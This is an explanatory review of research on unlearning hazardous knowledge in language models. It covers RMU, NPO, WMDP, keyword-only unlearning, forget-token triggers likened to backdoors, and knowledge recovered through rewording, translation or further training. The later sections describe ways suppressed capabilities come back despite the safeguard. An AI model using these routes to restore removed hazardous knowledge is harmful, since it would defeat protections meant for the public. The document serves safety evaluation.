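# Are dangerous capabilities in language models carried by distinctive terms or by general procedural reasoning?

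## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A hazardous capability is an AI system's ability to give real help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, acquire such capabilities while learning from very large collections of text. Developers try to remove these capabilities or prevent them from forming, and how well this can work depends on what the capabilities consist of. They may depend on distinctive terms, the names of organisms, tools and techniques that rarely appear elsewhere. Developers could then suppress those terms, or delete the documents that contain them, with little harm to the rest of the model. Or the capabilities may consist mostly of procedural reasoning, a general skill at carrying out, adapting and repairing a sequence of steps, which a model can learn from harmless text as well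 as dangerous text. Targeting specific terms would not remove that skill, and removing it would make the model worse at nearly everything.

The answer need not be the same everywhere. A capability can need both ingredients, and the mix may differ between biology and hacking.

### How a model learns, and how developers remove what it has learned

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare technical term may split into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them into new numbers, called activations, using stored multipliers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the passage through the layers as a gradual move towards more abstract patterns. After the last layer,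 the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.

Training a model means adjusting its weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that followed and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. Everything the model learns, whether about bread, French grammar or network security, is stored in one large set of unlabeled weights. Developers don't write any of these facts or rules into the model by hand.

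Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the strictest form of the goal: the changed weights should follow the same statistical distribution as the weights of a model that never saw the unwanted texts. For hazardous knowledge that standard is mostly out of reach, because a fact or a skill may come from documents that nobody has identified. Researchers instead collect a forget set, texts whose knowledge they want to remove, and a retain set, texts whose knowledge they want to keep. Most methods then adjust the weights to make a sum like this one small:

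$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

$L_f$ penalizes the model for still showing what is in the forget set, $L_r$ penalizes it for getting worse on the retain set, and the optional $\Omega$ penalizes it for moving far from its original weights. The three multipliers set how much each penalty counts. The choice of texts for the two sets therefore defines what "hazardous" means in this procedure.

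Xu and colleagues distinguish removing knowledge from behavioural suppression, which blocks an answer but may leave the underlying knowledge recoverable. The two can look identical to a user typing questions.

Unlearning can also remove knowledge it was meant to keep. In a trial on harmless subjects, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used an early form of their unlearning method to remove knowledge of law from a small model. Its score on law questions fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on jurisprudence, which they had hoped to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics barely lowered the mathematics score, from 34.6% to 33.5%, but that score had little room to fall because it started not far above chance.

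A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In a typical example, *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) froze a language model and trained a single linear layer on its last-layer activations to classify whether each question concerned something the model should forget. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information it was trained to detect, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

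In pretraining data filtering, developers remove chosen documents before training begins, so the model never learns from them. Bengio and colleagues list removing dangerous knowledge among the ordinary uses of data curation, along with deleting duplicates and protecting privacy. Li and colleagues object that someone who can train the model further may put the missing information back.

### Facts, procedures and repair

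People often use the word "knowledge" without distinguishing between facts, procedures and the skill of adapting a procedure when it goes wrong. Bread making involves all three. It is a fact that a levain is a culture of flour and water, raised by wild yeast and bacteria. The procedure is to mix, rest, fold, prove and bake the dough, in that order and for certain times. The baker needs the skill of adapting when the dough turns slack on a humid day and spreads across the table, which means deciding whether the cause is too much water, weak flour or too long a proof, and then responding to it.

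In baking, vocabulary and judgement usually go together, since people who bake seriously also read about baking, but either can exist without the other. Someone could learn terms like levain, autolyse, hydration, crumb and windowpane test from a glossary and never make an edible loaf. A baker may let flour and water stand before kneading for forty years without having heard that this pause is called "autolyse".

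Part of the baker's skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that a home bread machine and its manual captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine imitates the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and that the rest of its success comes from what other people contribute.

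Unlike a machine with a fixed programme, a language model was trained on many accounts of failed loaves and how bakers rescued them, and that text surely contains some of the baker's judgement. The comparison is still useful for measurement, because we cannot tell from a good loaf whose skill went into it. Similarly, a person who succeeds with a model's help may have supplied the judgement that the model lacked.

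### Three claims about terms

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anyone bake sourdough. A salient term is a word or name that marks a text as being about a particular subject. Such terms could matter to this project in three ways, and arguments about hazardous capabilities often shift from one to another.

- **Recognition:** terms are how a reader, a filter or a probe tells that a text is about sourdough.
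- **Suppression:** terms are what an intervention actually acts on when it makes the model stop helping.
- **Constitution:** terms are what the ability to bake sourdough consists of.

Recognition is the easiest claim to accept. Nearly every serious text on sourdough contains "levain" or one of a few dozen similar words, so a filter for those words will find most of the literature. Suppression can also hold. Suppose a developer trains the model on texts full of these words until it produces nonsense whenever one of them appears. Its score on exam questions written in the same vocabulary then drops to the level of guessing. A user later writes that a jar of flour and water has been bubbling on the shelf for a week, that the dough made with it tastes sour and will not hold its shape, and asks what to change. The message contains none of the words the model was trained on. If the model suggests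 less water and a shorter rise, it can still help someone bake sourdough, so constitution is false even though recognition and suppression both hold.

The example is invented, but the same gap could arise in real methods. Li and colleagues used keyword search to collect passages for their cybersecurity forget set. They then had a language model grade each passage, and kept only those that gave detailed, usable procedures rather than just discussing the subject. It is still unclear whether the unlearning acted on the words or the procedures, because the selected passages contained both.

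Ordinary evaluation can hide the difference because most unlearning benchmarks test forget questions and retain questions separately. *Position* (2024), a critique of these benchmarks, points out that a method can then do well simply by telling the two kinds of question apart and failing on the forget questions. The critique joins pairs of questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, so that each query concerns one author to forget and one to keep. Many algorithms that had looked successful struggled with these combined queries. Biology differs from this test because its facts are real and tied to thousands of others, but the result still shows that a low score on forget questions is weak evidence about what a model has lost.

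### Five tests and what each view predicts

Researchers can separate terms from procedures in five ways. The table gives the results to expect if the capability consists of terms, and those to expect if it consists mostly of procedural reasoning.

| Test | If terms are the capability | If procedural reasoning is most of it |
|---|---|---|
| The term is present but the hazard absent | An intervention that removes the capability also spoils harmless questions containing the term | An intervention that removes the capability can leave harmless uses of the term alone |
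| The content is present but the term absent | The model gives little help | The model helps about as well as before |
| Only terms are missing from the training data | The capability never forms | The model can do the task but lacks the names |
| The user hands missing facts back to the model | Any model recovers, strong or weak | Recovery depends on how well the model reasons |
| Developers train the model further | Only text with the missing terms restores the capability | Harmless text about similar procedures goes a long way |

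The easiest of these tests is to put a term into a harmless question. In the baking case, a developer would ask for the grammatical gender of the French noun "levain". A model that answers such questions correctly before unlearning and fails afterwards has become sensitive to the word. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, describes a benchmark called BLUR that, among other methods, inserts words related to the forget set into questions a model should still answer. A failure on this test supports the suppression claim. It does not bear on the constitution claim, since a clumsy intervention could make a model react to a word while leaving the underlying ability intact.

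Asking for the same content in other words is a broader test, provided the researcher also asks the original model the reworded question. Without that comparison, a wrong answer may only mean that the new wording was harder. One way to reword a question is to translate it. Pan and Wang trained a probe to detect questions about TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on the same questions in other languages. On the largest set, it detected 72% of them in Spanish, 17% in Italian and 7% in Chinese. Names often stay the same in Italian, so the probe cannot have relied on names alone. It had probably learned something about how the training questions were phrased. These results are evidence about whether the probe recognizes a question and don't show whether the model could answer it.

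Removing terms from the training data may be the most direct way to test whether they constitute a capability, but it separates the two views only if the surrounding instructions stay in place. If developers drop every document that mentions "levain", for example, they also remove the instructions for folding and proving and the advice about slack dough in those documents. A model trained on the rest may do badly on baking tasks because it lacks the term or because it lacks the instructions.

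Giving the same glossary to two models that have lost the relevant facts but differ in general ability can distinguish the two views. Both models should recover if the capability is a matter of terms, but the stronger one should benefit much more if it is mostly reasoning. Recovery in a single model fits both views, because a glossary should repair the damage whether the capability lies entirely in the terms or in reasoning that was never damaged.

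Further training is mainly a test of whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. A capability that comes back after a little training was probably still there. The proper comparison is with a model that never had the capability, which should take longer to learn it. The content of the training text matters just as much, and the early evidence is unclear on this point. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from a model, trained it further, and found that its score recovered. They write in the text that they used the retain set for this training, but in the caption to their graph they name the forget set. Recovery from retain-set text would suggest that the unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, whereas recovery from forget-set text could mean that the model had learned it again.

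### WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge

All of these tests require a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. Researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000.

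Li and colleagues report that specialists in each subject first drew up threat models, which outline the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need. They left out the most dangerous material and asked instead about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of it. If the secret were one baker's recipe for panettone, a proxy test might ask how to keep a stiff starter alive (a precursor), how to make brioche (a neighbour) and why the finished loaf should cool upside down (a component). At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two further specialists looked for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export rules.

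Sources give different sizes for the benchmark because it changed after the first preprint. The preprint had 4,157 questions, the number given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The released version has 3,668.

| Subject | First preprint | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

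Li and colleagues tested whether their public biology questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. While writing the questions, they had set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish, and they used these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions stand in for more dangerous facts, but it provides no evidence about whether a model can carry out dangerous tasks, because the private questions were also multiple-choice.

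According to the benchmark's makers, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They add that a model can earn the same mark by memorising a sentence as by understanding the material. This is a particular worry in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

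The scoring further limits what the test measures, because the model usually writes nothing. The researcher compares the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters and takes the most probable letter as its choice. Picking the right letter this way is closer to recognising a term than to fixing a procedure that has gone wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still used this method on the 408 chemistry questions in November 2026, and warned that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

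WMDP does test some reasoning, though. Nearly half of the cybersecurity questions in the first preprint, 1,090 of 2,225, required the model to interpret a piece of code or network data, and the biology part includes a little laboratory troubleshooting. Later tests go further. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and failed experiments, built around safer stand-ins for dangerous organisms. But the model still only has to choose the correct fix from a list, while someone in a laboratory would have to work it out.

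Tests that give models less help suggest that this matters. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on modifying real laboratory protocols, found models comparatively good at working out what experimental evidence supports. They did worse when a task required an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach, which may explain their trouble with troubleshooting and adaptation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with beginners in a physical laboratory, concluded that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work. Its models are well over a year old, and the beginners might not have noticed a wrong answer or known what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model, perhaps because some of what they needed to learn was easier to show than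 to write down.

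## Unlearning hazardous biology: how much of the effect comes from keywords

Hazardous biology is a good test of whether suppression acts on terms, because researchers can change an unlearning method's training text and measure how far the WMDP score still falls. Most of this work uses representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

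### How RMU and NPO change a model

In RMU, the developer picks a fairly early layer and trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations there, while ordinary text still produces the same activations as before. The later layers can't turn the useless activations into a sensible answer.

RMU's forget loss is

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

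Here $x$ is a passage from the forget set $D_f$, $|x|$ is its length in tokens, and $h_\theta(t)$ is the model's activations at the chosen layer for token $t$. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. The formula averages the squared distance between the activations and the target over the tokens in each passage, then over passages. Li and colleagues wanted the activations on hazardous text to be large because later layers in their experiments had trouble processing large activations.

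RMU's loss on hazardous text reaches zero only when every token, whether it is the name of a virus or the word "the", produces the same activations. *Forget What Comes Next* proposes a narrower method, PINT, which removes only the connection between the activations and the next token. RMU also removes everything else the activations contained.

The retain loss protects ordinary text:

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

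$D_r$ is the retain set, and $h_0(t)$ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so this loss grows as the changed model's activations on harmless text move away from the original's. RMU minimizes $L_f + \alpha L_r$, where $\alpha$ sets how much $L_r$ counts. It updates the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

Keywords become important, although neither loss refers to them, because common words occur in both sets. The forget loss pulls the activations of "the" towards the target in a virology paper, while the retain loss holds them in place in an encyclopaedia article. To satisfy both, the three layers need a cue that distinguishes hazardous passages from the rest. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers as a retain set, but they used Wikipedia passages instead because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different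 from the forget text. Technical vocabulary is an excellent cue for distinguishing virology papers from Wikipedia articles on every subject, and little in the training discourages the model from reacting to the same vocabulary in a harmless biology text.

After unlearning, the models behave much as this account predicts. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and compares it to a step function. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations of all later tokens in the prompt.

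RMU does well by the usual measures. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. Accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects used to check general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. SCRUB, the best of three older methods at lowering the biology score, brought it down to 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by seven points. RMU also worked on the larger Yi-34B, which dropped from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology and lost two points on MMLU. The small drops in overall MMLU accuracy mask sharp drops in virology and computer security, the exam's closest subjects to the forget sets, though college biology held up.

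Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's output instead. It adapts a method that trains chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it drops the preferred answers and uses the forget set as the rejected ones. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget loss is the average of $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The loss shrinks as $r$ shrinks, so training makes the text less likely. Pushing the probability down without limit can ruin a model, but NPO's push weakens during training. Differentiating the loss shows that the strength of the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and approaches 0 as the text becomes improbable. NPO is usually combined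 with ordinary next-token training on the retain set.

### Thirty passages and their keywords

Li and colleagues' forget corpora contain about 25,000 documents, but the standard RMU recipe uses only the first 600 for each subject. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested whether the recipe needs all 600. They unlearned Zephyr-7B on random subsets of the 600 biology passages and compared the results with unlearning on the full set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 100 minus the model's percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so a model whose accuracy has fallen to chance scores 75.

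| Forget set | Passages | RMU, effectiveness | RMU, MMLU | NPO, effectiveness | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 35.35 | 58.48 | 35.35 | 58.48 |
| Full set | 600 | 69.46 | 57.48 | 74.11 | 52.20 |
| Random 10% | 60 | 72.43 | 56.66 | 74.50 | 50.69 |
| Random 5% | 30 | 72.03 | 56.69 | 72.47 | 54.12 |

Thirty random passages, 5% of the full set, did as well as all 600. The figures for the random subsets are averages over five draws. With RMU, the 5% results had a standard deviation of 1.78 across draws, so their small lead over the full set is probably due to chance. The smaller sets needed more epochs, or passes through the text. RMU training used one pass through the full set, ten through the 10% subsets and twenty through the 5% subsets. Each of these runs therefore processed 600 passages, counting repeats, so they differed in the variety of text but hardly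 in the amount of training. Even 1% of the set, six passages, was enough after more than 70 epochs.

Pal and colleagues tried three established ways of picking the most useful passages, but the gains over random choice were mostly within the noise. Using 5% of the forget set also worked about as well as using all of it in cybersecurity, where RMU scored 73.57 with the full set and 73.32 with 5%. The same was true for a harmless task, making a model forget the text of the Harry Potter books. A score for reciting the books word for word fell from 99.56 to 5.38 with the full set and to 4.01 with a random 5%.

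Small and large forget sets also seem to lead to much the same model. Pal and colleagues blended the weights of a model unlearned on a subset with those of a model unlearned on the full set, and effectiveness stayed roughly constant whatever the proportions. If the two models had solved the problem in different ways, blending them would often have produced a model worse than either.

Pal and colleagues tested whether keywords could explain why so little text was enough. They had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, mark every word in each passage related to chemistry, biology or disease. They kept only those words, in their original order, and ran RMU on them for 300 epochs. Doing the same with baking terms might reduce "feed the levain at night and mix the dough once it has doubled" to "levain dough", which keeps the materials but loses the instructions.

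Unlearning on these strings produced most of the effect of unlearning on the complete passages, and this held across the subset sizes. Given the opening of a passage from the forget set, the keyword-trained model produced nonsense, as the other unlearned models did. In the published samples, the model unlearned on full passages writes symbols and broken fragments, while the keyword-trained model mostly repeats small English words such as "were" and "and". Its training strings left out those words, which may be why it could still produce them.

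This is good evidence that much of RMU's effect on WMDP can come from terms alone, but it has limits. The marked words covered the vocabulary of whole sciences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a short list of dangerous names. For a 5% subset, training repeated the keyword strings fifteen times as often as the full passages. Pal and colleagues also ran the keyword comparison only with RMU and only on biology.

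The bigger omission is that Pal and colleagues do not report the reverse experiment, unlearning on the passages with their keywords removed. They already had the text for it, because o1 returned each passage with the marked words replaced by asterisks. If unlearning on that text had lowered the score just as far, the keywords would be sufficient for unlearning but not necessary, and RMU could work from almost any sign that a passage is a biomedical paper. If it had not, the case for keywords would be much stronger.

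Another measurement by Pal and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the keyword explanation. A random 5% of the passages contained only about 14% of the full set's keywords, yet unlearning with it lowered the score as much as unlearning with the full set. They emphasize that 14% is nearly three times the subset's share of the text, and suggest that this concentration of influential words explains why small sets work. But since most of the keywords were missing, either a small core of frequent words produces nearly all of the effect, or the model responds to many terms that were absent from the unlearning text. In the second case, the model has learned to recognize a field from example terms, and a list of words would be a poor description of what it responds to.

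Pal and colleagues also offer a less interesting explanation: the passages in the forget set resemble one another, so a handful can stand in for the rest, and unlearning may be easy on this benchmark. This explanation has good support. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the papers that their question writers had used, so the training text and the exam share subjects and vocabulary. A model also fails the exam once it no longer picks the right letter, and causing that doesn't take a precise intervention. Redundancy explains why 30 passages can replace 600, but not why a string of nouns can replace a passage. An easy benchmark explains the second result only if scrambling the activations around biological words is enough to make a model fail, so this explanation overlaps with the keyword one. Under either explanation, a low WMDP score is less informative about what the model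 has lost.

### Harmless questions that contain a forget-token

If unlearning makes a model react to particular terms, those terms should also disrupt its answers to questions unrelated to hazardous biology. Thaker and colleagues, in the *Position* critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that RMU models are fragile when a general-knowledge question contains a word from the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, extended this finding to nine unlearning methods. They call any token that occurs in the forget set a forget-token, even when it appears in a harmless context.

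Their main test uses the MMLU exam. In each question, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with the name of a familiar virus that is common in the forget set, and left the question and the right answer unchanged. The table gives Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy before and after unlearning with five of the nine methods. The last column gives its accuracy on the altered questions after training with a remedy that adds random noise.

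| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget-token | With forget-token, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO, squared-error retain loss | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO, divergence retain loss | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO, squared-error retain loss | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

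Adaptive RMU sets the length of the target vector separately for each text. NPO derives from DPO, which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forget texts. The two retain losses measure in different ways how far the model's output has drifted from the original model's.

The original model did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a history question. After RMU, accuracy on them was 12.5 points below the original model's. The methods that act on output were generally even more fragile. One version of NPO fell to 29.4% and one version of DPO fell to chance, although both still scored above 50% on the ordinary exam.

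Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In unlearning, the forget set takes the place of the tampered data, and its tokens become triggers that set off the useless activations, though nobody intends this.

They also express the idea mathematically, assuming that a forget-token shifts the activations of a harmless question by a small random vector $\epsilon$, with variance $\eta$ in every direction. To a first approximation, the output then shifts by $J^\top\epsilon$, where $J$ records how strongly the output responds to each activation, and the covariance of that shift is $\eta J^\top J$. The error therefore grows with the size of the disturbance and with the model's sensitivity to it. Their evidence that the disturbance is random in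 this way is thin, since they checked only the two main directions in a space of thousands. However, the analysis predicts that a longer target vector should cause a larger disturbance, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as they raised $c$.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues took two-word phrases from the forget documents and measured how close each phrase was in meaning to its source document. The phrases closest in meaning to their documents did the most harm when they appeared in MMLU questions. So the unlearned models reacted most strongly to the words that mark a text as being about the forget set's subject.

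Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little random noise to the original model's activations on the retain set before using them as the training target. This makes the model less sensitive to small shifts when it reads harmless text, including the shift that a forget-token causes. RMU recovered 5 of the 12.5 lost points, while its WMDP score rose from 28.2% to 29.8%. Adaptive RMU and the DPO model in the table recovered almost completely. But RMU and its relatives gained little when the inserted phrases were chosen for being typical of their documents. Dang and colleagues describe the remedy as blurring the boundary around the trigger words while leaving the knowledge in place, not as better erasure.

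### Gaps that standard exams miss

A history question with a virus's name among its answers is an artificial case. A more realistic one is an ordinary biology question from a student who can't avoid the field's vocabulary. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions of this kind that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards.

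They took 200 passages from the WMDP biology forget set, picked five keywords from each, and had a language model write a harmless question around every keyword. A second model removed badly formed questions and any whose answer the forget set might contain, since unlearning is meant to make a model fail those, which left 105 of the original 1,000. The original Zephyr-7B and Li and colleagues' own RMU version answered in free text, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

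The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5 after unlearning. The share of answers receiving the lowest grade, which usually means gibberish or an unfinished reply, rose from zero to 45.7%. The same model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change. A broad exam can easily miss this kind of damage, because losing 25 points in one of 57 equally weighted subjects would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

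If 45.7% of the answers scored 1 and the overall average was 4.5, the remaining answers must have averaged about 7.4, almost as good as before. The model mostly either collapsed or answered normally, with little sign of a general decline in quality, which fits Łucki and colleagues' comparison with a step function. Every question was based on a keyword from the forget set, yet more than half of the answers did not collapse, so a keyword did not always trigger the collapse. Some words may be much stronger triggers than others, as Dang and colleagues found, or the surrounding sentence may matter too.

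Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions that make the unlearned model fail. On the 75 distinct questions the search found for RMU, 98.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see a failure, because the search kept only questions that had already caused one. The RMU questions were about as varied as the keyword questions and similar to them in meaning. One asked only how virology relates to other sciences. The researchers suggest that the specialized terms in the forget set kept the damage close to that set's subject.

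Repairing these gaps is difficult. Ko and colleagues tried it with LLMU, a different unlearning method, on a general collection of harmful requests. Initially, 38.5% of the answers to harmless keyword questions collapsed. Moving some of the failed questions into the retain set and unlearning again cut the share to 8.1%, but a second round raised it to 65.2%, and a third brought it to 27.6%. When they instead trained the finished model on the failed questions, the harmless answers came back, but so did some of the harmful ones. LLMU may differ from RMU in these respects. Still, these results are what one would expect if the method could not reliably separate a word's harmless uses from its harmful ones.

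### From suppression to capability

WMDP scores fall after training on keywords alone, which is good evidence that suppression acts on terms. This would show that the capability itself consists of terms only if a model that fails a question has lost the knowledge the question tests.

Dang and colleagues' altered exam shows that an unlearned model can fail a question because a particular word is present, whatever it knows about the subject. In the altered anatomy questions, a virus appeared as an obviously wrong option. Answering them required no knowledge of the virus, yet the model got many more of them wrong after unlearning than before. Its knowledge of anatomy had largely survived, since it still answered most of the exam as before when the virus was absent. WMDP's biology questions are full of such words, so a wrong answer there doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or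 is only reacting to the vocabulary.

The original model scored 34.8 points above guessing on the altered exam, in which a single term was placed in a wrong answer. RMU removed 12.5 of those points, more than a third. On WMDP, it removed nearly nine tenths of the margin above guessing. The trigger effect could explain most of that drop if a question packed with technical vocabulary lowers scores far more than one term does, but it could also explain much less. None of these experiments measures how much of the drop on the hazardous questions comes from the trigger effect.

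The keyword strings contained no steps, quantities or reasons, yet applying RMU to them still lowered the WMDP score. This may be because WMDP mostly rewards knowledge closely tied to names. If so, the result gives some support to the view that dangerous capabilities are carried by distinctive terms, but only for the kind of recall that a multiple-choice exam measures. The terms may also trigger a breakdown regardless of what the model knows. Under either explanation, we still don't know whether the model could plan or repair a laboratory procedure.

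There are better reasons to think that much of the knowledge survives. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than unlearn it, because it changes only three layers. They did find that probes trained to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations scored only slightly above chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But the probes read activations that RMU had already scrambled, so the result is weak evidence about what remains in the weights.

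Dang and colleagues found that further training brings suppressed knowledge back, as Deeb and Roger, among others, had reported earlier. This can happen even when the new text is about a different subject. A model can't learn virology from text about computer security, so if training on such text restores its knowledge of virology, that suggests unlearning had only hidden it.

A post on the research forum LessWrong, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, studies the same question by intervening directly on the activations. It describes a shallow part of RMU's effect, which floods the activations with junk, and a deeper part, which keeps some knowledge out of reach even after the junk is removed. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and restored a large share of its knowledge. RMU may have destroyed some of the rest, but the test can't distinguish destroyed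 knowledge from knowledge the repaired model still couldn't access.

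## The same knowledge asked for in different words

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, asking for it in another way may bring it back. Researchers have tested this mainly on novels, celebrities and invented authors, because they can publish every question and answer on these subjects. The results apply only partly to hazardous subjects, since most of the questions ask for a single fact.

### Unlearning Harry Potter by its names

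The clearest attempt to unlearn by vocabulary, and one of the earliest, is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make Llama-2-7B, a small open chat model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent, the obvious approach, worked poorly. It trains the model on the books with the usual objective reversed, penalizing it for predicting the next word correctly, but most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Penalizing the model on "Hello. My name is Harry" mostly damages its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. And after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less likely only makes "Hermione" the most likely next word.

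Eldan and Russinovich instead tried to train the model to predict the words it would have predicted if it had never read the books. They had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the novels and suggest a generic replacement for each, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They recorded the original model's predictions on the text with these replacements, then trained the model to make the same predictions on the real text. They aimed to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so that the model would continue a sentence about Harry as it would one about any boy called Jon.

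Some traces of the books survive the replacement of names, so they added a correction. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for tokens that this "reinforced" copy favoured more than the original did:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every token that could come next. In the combined method, $v_{\text{base}}$ comes from the text with generic names. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that the reinforced copy scored higher. The multiplier $\alpha$, set to 5, controls the size of the reduction. The token with the highest score after this step became the training target.

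The unlearning took about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for the model's original training. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. To measure the effect more broadly, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from the books and had GPT-4 rate how much familiarity with the books its continuations revealed. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on seven ordinary benchmarks dropped by at most 2.6 percentage points. The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, though benchmark scores dropped somewhat more, while the reinforced copy alone had little effect.

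They did find a few leaks, such as Hogwarts turning up in a list of famous fictional schools, and they released the model so that others could look for more. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked it ten informal questions. Two answers mentioned Harry Potter by name and two more came close. In one, the model correctly explained that a "muggle" is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series, but attributed the series to Terry Pratchett. When Shostack described the story in ordinary words instead, the model made up new characters. The answers show that some knowledge remained, but ten questions are too few to measure how much.

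Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more systematically. They confirmed that its familiarity score was 77% below the original model's, but suspected that this measure overstated the method's success, because a model can score high on familiarity only by writing Harry Potter terms, which the training had discouraged. On short-answer trivia about the books, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. On two-option questions it did only slightly worse, and for the easy ones a probe could read the right answer from its activations as accurately as from the original's.

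The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which an unlearned model readily answered questions in Russian about the books' characters. In Lynch and colleagues' larger test, the unlearned model stayed less familiar with the books than the original in both Spanish and Russian, so some of the forgetting carried over. But the original model also did badly in those languages, so any difference between the two could only be small.

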